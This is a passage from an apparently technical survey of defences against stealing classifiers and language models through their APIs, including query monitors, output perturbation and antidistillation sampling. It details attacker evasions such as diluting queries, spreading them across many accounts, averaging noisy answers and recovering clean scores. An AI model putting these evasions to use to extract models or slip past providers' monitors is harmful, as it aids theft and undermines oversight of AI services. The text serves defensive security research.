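Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, blocking any attacker who crossed the threshold. Attackers with a budget of 100,000 queries and a stock of unrelated photographs trained substitutes that were 81% to 94% accurate without the defence and 7% to 16% accurate with it. Attackers who altered a small number of real images lost much less accuracy. On the clothing images, they sent enough queries before being blocked to train a substitute with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without the defence.

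Liu, Guo and Dong's detector applies MMD to language-model traffic. A sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 queries with 20 random samples of past honest traffic and averages the results. To set the threshold, it compares honest samples with each other 1,000 times and takes the score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed. The window can hold queries from one account or from many customers together.

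In tests on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with honest ones, the detector flagged 0.3% of purely honest windows and every window in which extraction queries made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the traffic. At 10%, it flagged 93.7% of windows on average, and at 5% only 59.0%.

The steep fall has a mathematical explanation. If honest queries follow a distribution $P_b$ and extraction queries follow $P_a$, and the attacker's share of the window is $\rho$, then

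$$\text{MMD}^2\big((1-\rho)P_b + \rho P_a,\; P_b\big) = \rho^2 \, \text{MMD}^2(P_a, P_b).$$

At a share of 5%, the squared discrepancy is 1/400 of its undiluted value and can be too small to distinguish from the random variation between honest samples. This variation is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so detecting half the share takes a window about four times as large. On five of the pairings, the detection rate at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

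### What dilution costs the attacker

Hiding extraction queries among ordinary ones, or diluting them, costs queries. An attacker who needs $E$ extraction queries and keeps them to a share $\rho$ of the traffic must send

$$\frac{E}{\rho} \text{ queries in all, of which } \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,E \text{ are cover.}$$

If extraction queries make up 5% of an attacker's traffic, sending 10,000 of them takes 200,000 queries in total, including 190,000 sent only as cover. The table lists these query counts beside the average detection rates from Liu, Guo and Dong.

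| Share of extraction queries | Total queries for 10,000 extraction queries | Cover queries per extraction query | Windows flagged by the MMD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 20,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 40,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 9 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 200,000 | 19 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 99 | Not tested |

Lowering the share of extraction queries from 10% to 5% adds 100,000 queries to the total, and lowering it from 5% to 1% adds 800,000 more. Even 5% may not be low enough for an attacker who uses one account. At that share, the attacker's 200,000 queries fill 133 windows. If the detector flags each window with a probability of 59%, independently of the others, the attacker has about a 1% chance of getting through the first five undetected, and those five contain only 375 extraction queries. However, 59% is an average over fourteen pairings, and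 an attack whose queries are closer to ordinary use could last much longer.

Pal and colleagues tested dilution against VarDetect. On the clothing classifier, attackers who kept extraction queries to 5% of their traffic escaped, while those at 15% were caught. VarDetect also caught attackers at 15% on the other two classifiers, except one who sent unrelated photographs to the traffic-sign model and was caught only at 25%. The researchers conclude that the defence multiplies an attacker's queries by 4 to 6.67. Those figures correspond to shares of 25% and 15%, at which VarDetect still caught the attackers, so escaping detection must require a larger increase. On the clothing images, the factor is between 6.67 and 20.

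It is also unclear which threshold this experiment used, because the main text gives 0.25 and the appendix gives 0.5. At 0.25, VarDetect also raised alarms on honest users of two of the three classifiers when they sent related images from classes outside the training data, but at 0.5 it did not.

The arithmetic assumes that the attacker has an unlimited supply of ordinary inputs. Mei and colleagues assume the opposite, and argue that a detector should then use a small window. Their own detector, D-ADD, compares an account's last 16 or 32 queries with the target's training data, class by class, and answers at random if the two differ too much. Suppose that the attacker has $H$ ordinary images and that a window passes if at least one image in every $M+1$ is ordinary. By spacing the ordinary images evenly, the attacker can get at most

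$$\min(N,\, M+1) \cdot H$$

queries past a window of size $N$. With 500 ordinary images and a requirement of one in ten, a large window lets 5,000 queries through. A window of four lets through 2,000, because most such windows contain no ordinary image at all. Small windows suit D-ADD because the target's own features separated the images in these tests very clearly. The text detector needed large windows to find much fainter differences.

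Mei and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10 by mixing 5,000 real images from the collection with photographs from CIFAR-100. The substitute reached 89.4% accuracy without the defence and 27.5% with it. A substitute trained only on the 5,000 real images reached 70.5%. They consider the defence robust to the attack because mixing in other photographs lowered the accuracy. But an informed attacker with those 5,000 images would leave out the others. D-ADD is meant to answer such images truthfully, so this attacker's substitute would have an accuracy closer to 70.5% than to 27.5%.

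### Splitting traffic over accounts

An attacker with several accounts can avoid sending cover queries. PRADA and VarDetect both examine each account separately and need about 100 queries before they compute a score. If an attacker spreads 10,000 extraction queries over 102 accounts, each account sends fewer than 100, and neither detector tests them. Diluting the extraction queries to 5% of the traffic would instead take 200,000 queries in total. The attacker needs more accounts in exchange, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts will defeat PRADA. Sending the queries more slowly from a single account would not help, because both detectors count queries regardless of how far apart they arrive.

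A provider can respond by testing accounts earlier. D-ADD fills each new account's window with images from the target's training data, so it can compute a score from the first query. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the window held 16 images and the standard attack sent 50,000, so if each account could send only about 16 before detection, the attacker would need more than 3,000 accounts. Mei and colleagues also estimate that an attacker would need thousands, and note that providers commonly limit how many accounts one user can create. Such limits may slow an attacker, but AI companies have reported extraction campaigns that used networks of accounts.

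Another response is to look for accounts that work together. *FDINet* (2023) measures how much an account's queries deviate from the target model's training data, using features computed by the target, and links accounts with similar deviations. An attacker who knows this could give each account a different type of query. *SAME* (2023) avoids the problem by scoring each query separately, based on how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the image after part of it is masked. Splitting traffic across accounts does not affect these scores, but the detector cannot use patterns that appear only across many queries.

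The MMD detector can examine all customers' traffic together, so that each window contains queries from different accounts. But then an attacker doesn't need to send cover queries, because honest customers' queries serve the same purpose. On a service that handles ten million queries a day, 10,000 extraction queries sent in one day make up 0.1% of the traffic, far below 5%, the lowest share in the tests. Spreading them over ten days reduces the share to 0.01%. An alarm on a shared window also doesn't identify the account responsible.

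Slow extraction can also contaminate the records that the provider uses as its sample of honest traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong added extraction queries to these records and recalculated the threshold. When extraction queries made up 1% of the records, the detection rate for windows containing 5% extraction queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the records, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows but only 0.3% of windows containing 5% extraction queries, because those windows now matched the records. A provider can guard against this by starting from trusted records and controlling later updates, but it must keep updating them because honest customers' traffic also changes over time.

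### Choosing queries that look ordinary

An attacker can also disguise the extraction queries themselves. Pal and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full access to VarDetect's encoder $f_\mu$ and knew the centre $\mu_C$ of the latent region for the target's data. The attacker changed each image $x$ repeatedly by the rule

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \lVert f_\mu(x) - \mu_C \rVert\big),$$

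where $\epsilon$ is the size of each step. On handwritten digits, the attack failed at all five step sizes they tried, with up to 5,000 steps.

This result is weak evidence for the defence. The published rule adds the gradient of the distance, which moves a query away from the centre, but an attacker who wants to look ordinary should subtract it. The plus sign may be a misprint. Even so, complete failure by an attacker with full access is a warning sign that researchers on evasion attacks learned to look for. Unlike an evasion attacker, someone stealing a model can change an image as much as they like, and could in principle turn it into an ordinary digit that VarDetect would accept. It is harder to disguise queries without making them less useful for training a copy, and this experiment did not measure the copy's quality.

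Liu, Guo and Dong measured both detection and quality. They used MeaeQ, an attack that selects Wikipedia passages as queries, to copy a classifier that labels SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative. One adapted version penalises queries that increase the MMD. The other, called projection, favours queries closer to the region the detector accepts.

| Attack | Windows flagged at 5% | Windows flagged at 10% or more | Substitute's accuracy | Substitute's fidelity |
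|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MeaeQ | 84.0% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| With MMD penalty | 70.0% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Projection | 78.0% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Disguising their queries did little to help the attackers avoid detection and made their substitute model much less accurate. Guessing would be right about half the time on a two-class task, so the adapted attackers' substitute lost roughly a third of the original's advantage over guessing. The attackers were still caught every time their queries made up 10% or more of the traffic.

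Even the small reduction in detection could be due to chance. The paper gives 50 windows for each setting in a single run. If each rate comes from that many windows, the fall from 84% to 78% is a difference of three windows, and the fall from 84% to 70% is a difference of seven.

A larger uncertainty is whether the loss of accuracy would occur with other attacks and data. MeaeQ chooses from Wikipedia text, and the passages that most resemble film reviews may not be the most useful for training a copy. An attacker who collects real reviews from the web would have queries that look ordinary and make good training data. The image experiments suggest the same. The 5,000 real photographs in the D-ADD test produced a much better copy than the disguised mixture did, and the attacker with suitable images in the proof-of-work experiments had to do almost no extra work. The trade-off between disguise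 and quality may therefore apply mainly to attackers who lack suitable data.

Liu, Guo and Dong describe their adaptive test as representative rather than exhaustive. They expect that stronger attackers could choose from larger pools of queries, paraphrase them, or match the distribution of honest traffic more closely while keeping the queries useful. They present the detector as a baseline for monitoring, not as a complete defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. If extraction queries followed exactly the same distribution as honest ones, no test of the queries alone could tell them apart. Theorists have studied how close an attacker can get to this limit.

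## Altering a classifier's outputs, and attackers who undo the alteration

A provider that cannot tell an attacker's queries from a customer's can still change the answers. Output perturbation starts from the clean answer, a list of confidence scores $y$ with one score $y_k$ for each class $k$, and returns an altered list $\hat{y}$ in its place. Customers may use the scores as well as the predicted class, so most designs keep the top class unchanged and limit the total change to some $\epsilon$:

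$$\arg\max_k \hat{y}_k = \arg\max_k y_k, \qquad \sum_k |\hat{y}_k - y_k| \le \epsilon.$$

Both lists sum to 1, so the total change cannot exceed 2. A limit of 1, which most of the experiments below use, lets the provider move half of the total probability from some classes to others.

An attacker who knows about the alteration can train only on the part of the output it leaves intact, or repeat queries and average the answers. A more ambitious attacker can learn a function that turns altered scores back into clean ones. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes such functions as recovery mechanisms.

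### From rounding to poisoned answers

The simplest alteration is rounding. Scores of 0.12, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.31 become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. A provider can also drop the scores and return only the predicted class, called a hard label.

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these steps reduce the accuracy of a substitute when the attacker trains on the answers as given. One target recognised 200 species of bird with 82.19% accuracy. The attacker sent it 50,000 photographs of general subjects and trained a substitute with the same architecture. The substitute reached 71.28% accuracy when trained on unaltered scores, 63.27% on rounded scores and 49.10% on hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 87.32%, 86.91% and 83.51%. The scores probably matter more for the birds because they show which of the 200 species look alike, whereas with only ten classes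 they add less to the label.

Lee and colleagues proposed a smoother alteration in 2019, the reverse sigmoid. With $\sigma$ as the squeezing function from logistic regression, it returns

$$\hat{y}_k = \alpha\Big(y_k - \beta\big(\sigma(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(y_k)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength, $\gamma$ sets the shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results to sum to 1. High scores fall and low ones rise. On CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.21$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. If the target is 99.1% sure of one class and gives each of the other nine 0.1%, these settings produce an answer of about 62% for the top class and 4% for each of the others. The smallest scores rise most, so a class at 0.01% can end up above one at 0.1%. Two different clean scores can also produce the same altered score, which makes the formula harder to reverse.

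Adaptive misinformation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced in 2020, alters only some of the answers. A detector checks whether an input resembles the target's training data. If it does, the sender gets the target's unaltered answer, and if not, the answer comes from another model trained to be wrong. The method has the same weakness as the query detectors, since an attacker whose images resemble the training data will mostly get unaltered answers. It also gives legitimate customers some wrong answers. In Tang and colleagues' tests on a classifier for the 256 kinds of object in the Caltech-256 collection, it lowered the target's accuracy from 85.67% to 84.16%.

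Prediction poisoning, published by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz in 2020, takes aim at the attacker's training. Suppose that the attacker trains a substitute $F$, with parameters $w$, on the answer $y$ to input $x$. The usual loss is $-\sum_k y_k \log F_k(x; w)$, and its gradient is

$$g(y) = -\sum_k y_k \, \nabla_w \log F_k(x; w).$$

The scores act as weights in this sum, so changing them changes the direction in which the attacker adjusts the parameters. The defence looks for the altered scores that turn this direction furthest from the true one:

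$$\max_{\hat{y}} \; \left\lVert \frac{g(\hat{y})}{\lVert g(\hat{y}) \rVert} - \frac{g(y)}{\lVert g(y) \rVert} \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{within the limit on distortion.}$$

Each fraction is a vector of length 1, so the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The method is called MAD, for maximising angular deviation. The provider cannot see the attacker's parameters, so it must compute the gradients on a stand-in model. It must also solve a new optimisation problem for every query. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured 30.76 seconds per 1,000 queries with MAD, compared with 1.28 seconds for the undefended classifier.

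### Training on the top label alone

Altering only the scores does not stop an attacker who discards them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment on Caltech-256, an attacker who trusted the scores from MAD got a substitute model with 66.20% accuracy. An attacker who kept only the top label got 72.47%, the same as with a provider that returns hard labels, because MAD had left the top labels unchanged.

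This means that, with the same queries and training, a defence that preserves the top class can reduce a substitute's performance by no more than the gap between a substitute trained on clean scores and one trained on labels. That gap was 22.2 percentage points for the bird dataset, 10.5 for Caltech-256, 10.4 for CIFAR-100 and only 3.8 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

Attackers may also do better with labels than these figures suggest. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that every paper comparing labels with scores had reported better substitutes from scores. But in their own experiments, where attackers saw only labels, the substitutes often matched or beat those from earlier work that assumed a stronger attacker. The experiments covered 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers,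 with budgets of 1,000 to 45,000 queries.

To push an attacker below the floor, the provider must sometimes return the wrong class. Customers then get wrong answers too, so designers who use this defence usually return wrong classes at random or only to accounts that look suspicious.

### Averaging repeated answers

Take a classifier with two classes whose provider makes each answer wrong 30% of the time, with a fresh random draw for every query. An attacker who sends the same input nine times and goes with the majority will be right whenever at least five of the answers are right, which has the probability

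$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} \, 0.7^k \, 0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90.$$

Suppose a defence for a two-class classifier returns the correct label 70% of the time, independently for each query. An attacker who repeats a query nine times and takes the most common answer gets the correct label 90% of the time. Fifteen repeats would raise this to 95%, and 25 to about 98%. The attacker usually does even better with more than two classes, because the wrong answers are spread over several classes and the correct one only has to be the most common.

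Repeating queries leaves the attacker with a smaller training set. With 45,000 queries, the attacker can label 45,000 images with 70% accuracy, or query 5,000 images nine times each and label them with 90% accuracy. Repeating is not always better, since training evens out some random errors across similar images.

The provider can defeat simple repetition by fixing the noise for each input. It might hash the input together with a secret key and use the result to decide whether to give a wrong answer. The same image then always gets the same answer, so an attacker who sends it nine times learns no more than one who sends it once. A long random key would meet Kerckhoffs's standard.

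An informed attacker would next try nearly identical inputs. Rotating a photograph slightly or changing one pixel gives a different hash and therefore a new draw, but rarely changes the clean answer. In the smoothing attack, first used against watermarks, the attacker similarly queries several randomly shifted or rotated versions of each image and averages the results.

Tang and colleagues found that querying several versions of each picture and combining the answers helps even when there is no noise to remove. Against a provider that returns only hard labels, this raised the substitute's accuracy from 49.10% to 53.33% on the birds and from 55.54% to 61.19% on CIFAR-100. If the provider labels eight of ten versions of a picture "sparrow" and two "finch", the attacker can use those proportions as rough confidence scores. This takes several queries per picture, so the accuracies being compared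 don't come from the same number of queries.

A provider could respond by giving near-identical inputs the same noise, for example by making the noise depend on coarsely rounded clean scores. The alteration then behaves like a fixed function of the clean answer, which an attacker can try to learn to reverse. Tang and colleagues consider only fixed alterations, arguing that an attacker with an unlimited query budget can turn any random alteration into a fixed one by averaging.

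### D-DAE: recognise the defence, then restore the scores

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack for someone who suspects that a provider alters its answers but does not know how. The attack takes them from the second level of the scale set out earlier, where the attacker is aware of some defence, to the third, where the attacker knows the method.

The attacker first trains several small classifiers, called shadow models, whose unaltered scores are fully visible. The attacker applies each known defence to these scores to produce examples of altered answers. These examples are used to train another model, the meta-classifier, to identify which defence altered a set of answers. The attacker then runs the meta-classifier on the answers collected from the target.

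Once the attacker has identified the defence, they can train a generative network to restore the scores. The network learns to predict clean scores from altered ones, using pairs of both produced by the shadow models. The attacker then passes the target's answers through this network and trains the substitute on the output. None of these steps needs extra queries to the target, though training all the models takes computation.

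When Tang and colleagues ran the restoration step against the bird classifier, it helped against some defences and hurt against others. Substitutes trained on restored scores reached 60.94% accuracy against MAD, up from 49.90% without restoration, and 61.41% against the reverse sigmoid, up from 57.71%. But accuracy fell from 63.27% to 46.10% against rounding, and from 52.09% to 39.09% against adaptive misinformation. Small shadow models may produce scores unlike the target's, so the network learns corrections that don't carry over. An attacker who first tests restoration on their own models can notice this and leave the scores as they are.

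### Bayesian recovery

Tang and colleagues also asked how well anyone could restore the scores. If the aim is the smallest expected squared error, there is a standard answer. The best guess is the average of all the clean answers that could have led to the altered one, weighted by how likely each is:

$$r^*(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \hat{y}\,].$$

Rounding scores to one decimal place hides very little from an attacker. A returned score of 0.3 could have been anything from 0.25 to 0.35, so guessing 0.3 is never wrong by more than 0.05. Returning only a hard label hides more, because the label fits every list of scores with the same top class, and the average of those lists is a poor estimate of the scores for any particular image.

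For more complicated defences, the attacker builds a lookup table by generating many possible clean answers, running the defence on each, and storing the pairs. When the target returns an altered answer, the attacker finds the entries whose altered versions nearly match it and averages their clean versions. A full table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues ran the partial Bayes attack, which restores each answer separately and searches only a small region of possible scores.

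That shortcut affects how to interpret the results, because the paper describes the region as the neighbourhood of the true clean answer, which a real attacker does not have. The attack is therefore a more severe test than a realistic theft would be, and a defence that fails it might still hinder real attackers, who have to search more widely. The same caution applies to D-DAE+, an improved restoration network that Tang and colleagues also trained using the table.

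### ModelGuard's two versions

ModelGuard is Tang and colleagues' own defence. The weaker version, ModelGuard-W, assumes that the attacker will train on the altered scores more or less as they arrive. It minimises

$$\sum_k \hat{y}_k \log y_k$$

subject to the limits on distortion and the top class. Since $\log y_k$ is most negative where the clean score is smallest, the solution moves probability to the classes that the target considers least likely. Take four classes with clean scores of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%. With $\epsilon = 1$, the best solution is 40%, 7%, 13% and 40%, with the top class kept ahead by a hair. An attacker who trusts this answer teaches the substitute that the least plausible class is as good as the right one.

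The stronger version, ModelGuard-S, is designed for an attacker who restores the clean scores as well as possible, so it tries to return scores that reveal little about them. It sorts clean answers into groups and returns the same scores for every answer in a group. For each top class, it keeps an ordered list of reference answers. For each query, it returns the first reference on the relevant list within $\epsilon$ of the clean answer. If there is none, it adds the clean answer to the end of the list and returns that.

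The defence returns the first matching reference in the list so that the answer to a given input never changes. If it returned the nearest reference instead, a repeated query could get a different answer after a new reference joined the list, and the attacker would learn from the change that the clean answer lay near the border between two groups.

The paper supports this design with an inequality. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes, let $\tilde{Y}$ be the attacker's restored scores and $h(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ the uncertainty about the clean scores $Y$ that remains after seeing the altered ones. Then

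$$\frac{1}{NC}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{Y} - Y \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat{Y})\Big).$$

No restoration method can get around this limit on how closely an attacker can recover the scores, but the limit doesn't apply to the accuracy of the substitute model, which can still learn from the labels.

The table gives the accuracy of substitutes for the bird classifier in Tang and colleagues' tests. The last column shows the best result from all their attacks, including those that use synthetic images.

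| Defence | Scores used as received | After partial Bayes recovery | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.28% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Rounding | 63.27% | 66.33% | 66.33% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.71% | 71.35% | 71.35% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.09% | 71.61% | 71.61% |
| MAD | 49.90% | 71.16% | 71.16% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 67.69% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 52.97% | 55.56% | 55.56% |
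| Hard labels only | 49.10% | 33.76% | 53.33% |

ModelGuard-W is among the weak defences after partial Bayes recovery, although it has the best result by a wide margin, 32.14%, against attackers who use the scores as received. That figure is misleading even without recovery, since an attacker who keeps only the top label gets 49.10%. The reverse sigmoid, adaptive misinformation and MAD lose practically all their effect after recovery. Only the two defences that merge many clean answers into one remain effective.

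ModelGuard-S protects a model about as well as hard labels do, but still gives scores to customers who need them, with a total error of at most 1. Its protection is less impressive for simple tasks. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on ModelGuard-S produced a substitute with 85.36% accuracy, compared with 87.86% for the best attack on the undefended model.

An attacker may also be able to exploit the rule for new references. An answer that starts a new group goes out unaltered, so an attacker could look for inputs with unusual scores and collect the unaltered answers. There may be few such groups for each class when $\epsilon$ is as large as 1, which would keep the gain small. None of the attacks in the comparison tried this.

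ModelGuard's designers ran these tests themselves, although they wrote a stronger attack than the ones available and published figures showing that one of their two versions fails. Another team checked part of the result in QUEEN, where partial Bayes recovery against ModelGuard-W on CIFAR-10 raised the substitute's accuracy from 74.88% to 85.16%. Tang and colleagues had found a similar rise, from 75.06% to 85.63%.

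### QUEEN: reversing the attacker's gradient

QUEEN goes further than MAD and tries to point the attacker's gradient in exactly the opposite direction. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to a substitute's raw scores is $p - y$, where $p$ is the substitute's current prediction and $y$ is the answer it is training on. If the provider returns

$$\tilde{y} = 2p - y,$$

the gradient becomes $p - (2p - y) = -(p - y)$, and each training step undoes what an honest answer would have taught. The provider does not know $p$, so it estimates it by averaging the predictions of shadow models trained on parts of its own data.

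Suppose the target gives two classes 90% and 10%, and the shadow models give them 60% and 40%. The formula returns 30% and 70%, which reverses the predicted class. In other cases it returns negative numbers, so the provider must use the closest direction that is a valid list of scores.

Such answers would ruin the service if every customer received them. QUEEN therefore tracks how much of each class a user has explored. It maps every query to a point on a plane where the target's training images form one cluster per class, and adds up the area that the user's queries have covered near the centre of each cluster. Queries near a cluster's centre get unaltered answers until the area covered there passes a threshold, and reversed answers after that. For queries far from the centre, QUEEN shifts the scores towards an unrelated class, stopping just before the top label changes. The target's accuracy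 still falls from 92.74% to 90.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.84% to 83.16% on Caltech-256.

Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN against attackers who restore the scores. The next table shows how much difference restoring them made. All the attackers sent 50,000 natural images.

| Target's data | No defence | QUEEN, scores as received | QUEEN, top label only | QUEEN, D-DAE | QUEEN, partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
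| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 10.00% | 81.17% | 78.21% | 84.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 1.0% | 53.47% | 58.37% | 56.45% |
| Birds | 80.79% | 0.5% | 69.88% | 70.19% | 69.14% |
| Caltech-256 | 83.57% | 0.39% | 69.41% | 66.26% | 72.44% |

An attacker who trains on the scores as received gets a model that guesses at random. But keeping only the top label takes no skill or extra queries, and the resulting model reaches 81.17% on CIFAR-10. The reversal evidently leaves most top labels correct, and an attacker needs little else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN has limited effect once an attacker can recover the correct top class, and they leave stronger protection to future work. They point out that D-DAE requires many shadow models and meta-classifiers, which take non-negligible resources, but an attacker who discards the scores needs none of them.

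QUEEN lowers the accuracy of the best attacker's substitute by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 on Caltech-256 and the birds, compared with no defence. It is hard to say whether QUEEN beats the alternatives, because Chen and colleagues compared it with ModelGuard-W but left out ModelGuard-S, on the grounds that the W version is better in most cases. In Tang and colleagues' tests with natural images, ModelGuard-W did better against D-DAE, but ModelGuard-S did better against partial Bayes recovery and left the best attacker with a less accurate substitute on all four datasets. The two papers' figures for the birds can't be compared directly either, because the substitute copied from an undefended model reached 80.79% in one and 71.28% in the other.

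The smoothing attack in the QUEEN paper also did worse than a simpler attack when there was no defence, a symptom familiar from research on evasion attacks. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model, smoothing produced a substitute with 65.43% accuracy, while training directly on the model's answers gave 87.42%. Tang and colleagues got 87.86% from smoothing in a similar experiment. The QUEEN paper's version was probably not working properly, so the 10.00% it reached against QUEEN is weak evidence for the defence.

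Some providers train the model itself to resist theft, rather than altering its answers one by one. They train it to stay accurate for customers while a simulated attacker learns as little as possible from it. A real attacker then has no unaltered answers to recover. But the protection is tuned to the simulated attacker, and an attacker who knows the defence can choose different inputs, a different architecture or a different training method. The attacker also still gets a correct label whenever the model classifies correctly, so the floor set by top labels applies here too.

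### ADAGE: altered answers from graph networks

Graph neural networks make predictions about the members of a network, such as the papers in a citation database, from both their own features and their neighbours'. Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, protect them by making answers less reliable as a user explores more of the network. The provider divides its training graph into communities, groups whose members have many links with one another, and assigns each query to the nearest one. If a user has so far touched a fraction $\tau$ of the communities, the provider swaps the score of the predicted class with that of a randomly chosen class with probability

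$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta(1 - 2\tau)}}.$$

At the paper's setting of $\eta = 10$, the provider swaps 0.7% of answers for a user who has covered a quarter of the communities, 50% for one who has covered half, and 99.3% for one who has covered three quarters. For networks that return embeddings (lists of numbers describing each member), the provider adds random noise that grows in a similar way.

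On a graph of 3,025 research papers in three classes, the accuracy of copies of one type of network fell from 88.53% to 36.90%, not much better than guessing. Customers who kept to one community saw almost no change. Xu and colleagues accept that an honest customer with very varied queries would get worse answers.

They then tested an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers. With up to 200 repeats, the copies were about as poor as with none. The copies improved at 1,000 repeats, but at 2,000 the attacker who received embeddings was still about 14% short of the accuracy reached without the defence. The largest attack on this graph queries 226 papers, so repeating each query 1,000 times takes 226,000 queries.

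The earlier example needed only nine repeats because its noise was weaker. At 75% coverage, if the random class is drawn from all three, the right class comes up 33.8% of the time and each wrong one 33.1%. Detecting that difference reliably takes tens of thousands of answers. Noise on embeddings shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so 200 repeats reduce it by a factor of about 14 and 1,000 by about 32.

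Xu and colleagues suggest adding the same noise whenever a query is repeated, so that averaging the answers doesn't remove it. An attacker could then change a paper's features or links slightly and query the model again, as with the rotated photographs.

A less demanding approach is to avoid triggering the noise. Xu and colleagues gave one attacker perfect knowledge of the communities and had it query mostly within a single one. Its copy reached 55.17% accuracy from embeddings, against 31.96% for an attacker without that knowledge and 87.26% with no defence. Staying mostly in one community gives the attacker less noisy answers but little information about the rest of the graph.

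An attacker could avoid this dilemma by using several accounts. By the published formula, four accounts that each keep to a different quarter of the communities would together cover the whole graph with fewer than 1% of their labels swapped. For embeddings, Xu and colleagues transform each account's answers differently, so the attacker must first learn to convert one account's answers into another's. With one type of network, the conversion remained noticeably inexact until the two accounts shared more than 80% of the available queries, far more than the attack itself uses. They also report that adding accounts did not make the attack worthwhile under their assumptions. Labels are harder to disguise this way because customers must be able to read them. For networks that return labels, Xu and colleagues suggest requiring more computation for queries that reveal more information, as in the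 proof-of-work scheme, or making it harder to open accounts.

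## Degrading a language model's text as training data, and attackers who clean it

When a language-model API returns only text, the provider has no confidence scores to alter, so it has to change the words themselves. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), but it picks one token and sends only that. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOGe* that defences built for attackers who copy the probabilities don't apply to a competitor who trains on the text.

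In one respect, a provider has more room to degrade text than a classifier's output. Most of what a copy learns from a classifier comes from the top label, which the provider can't change without giving customers wrong answers. A reasoning model also writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, and a copy can learn far more from this than from the final answer. A provider might therefore keep the answers correct and damage only the working. Allouah and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning text. The difference was much smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where it scored 11.3% after training on answers alone and 12.1% to 16.3% after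 training on reasoning text.

### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model picks each token. The provider uses a proxy student, a small stand-in for the attacker's model, to estimate which tokens would harm a copy. MAD uses the same kind of stand-in for classifiers.

Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's parameters and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a set of problems, so that a higher loss means a worse model. If the proxy took one small training step of size $\eta$ on the token $x_{t+1}$, its loss would change by about

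$$\eta \, \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P) \big\rangle.$$

A positive value means that learning this token makes the proxy worse. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, but there is a shortcut. The provider computes $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ once, makes a second copy of the proxy shifted slightly in that harmful direction, and checks which tokens the shifted copy finds more likely:

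$$\hat{\Delta}(x_{t+1}) = \frac{\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$

Running the two versions once each gives this estimate for all tokens. The target then draws its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(x_{t+1})\Big),$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the target's parameters, $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that $\tau = 1$ and the target would choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ is 0 for the first word and 0.7 for the second, the probabilities become 43% and 57%. A word that the target considers very unlikely stays unlikely unless its estimated harm is very large.

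Savani and colleagues protected a target model with 7 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the attacker's model. When the target still had 70% accuracy, copying it left the attacker's model worse than if it had not copied. Raising the temperature had the same effect only once the target's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the trade-off on GSM8K at about a 40% loss of accuracy for the copy and a 20% loss for the target.

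That is a serious drawback for honest customers, who also wait longer for answers. Allouah and colleagues measured generation times 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. The text can also become unreadable. In one of their examples, a solution about a spaceship breaks off after a sentence and repeats the word "raiding" line after line. Accuracy scores don't reflect this if the final answer is still correct, which is why *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues for measuring fluency as well.

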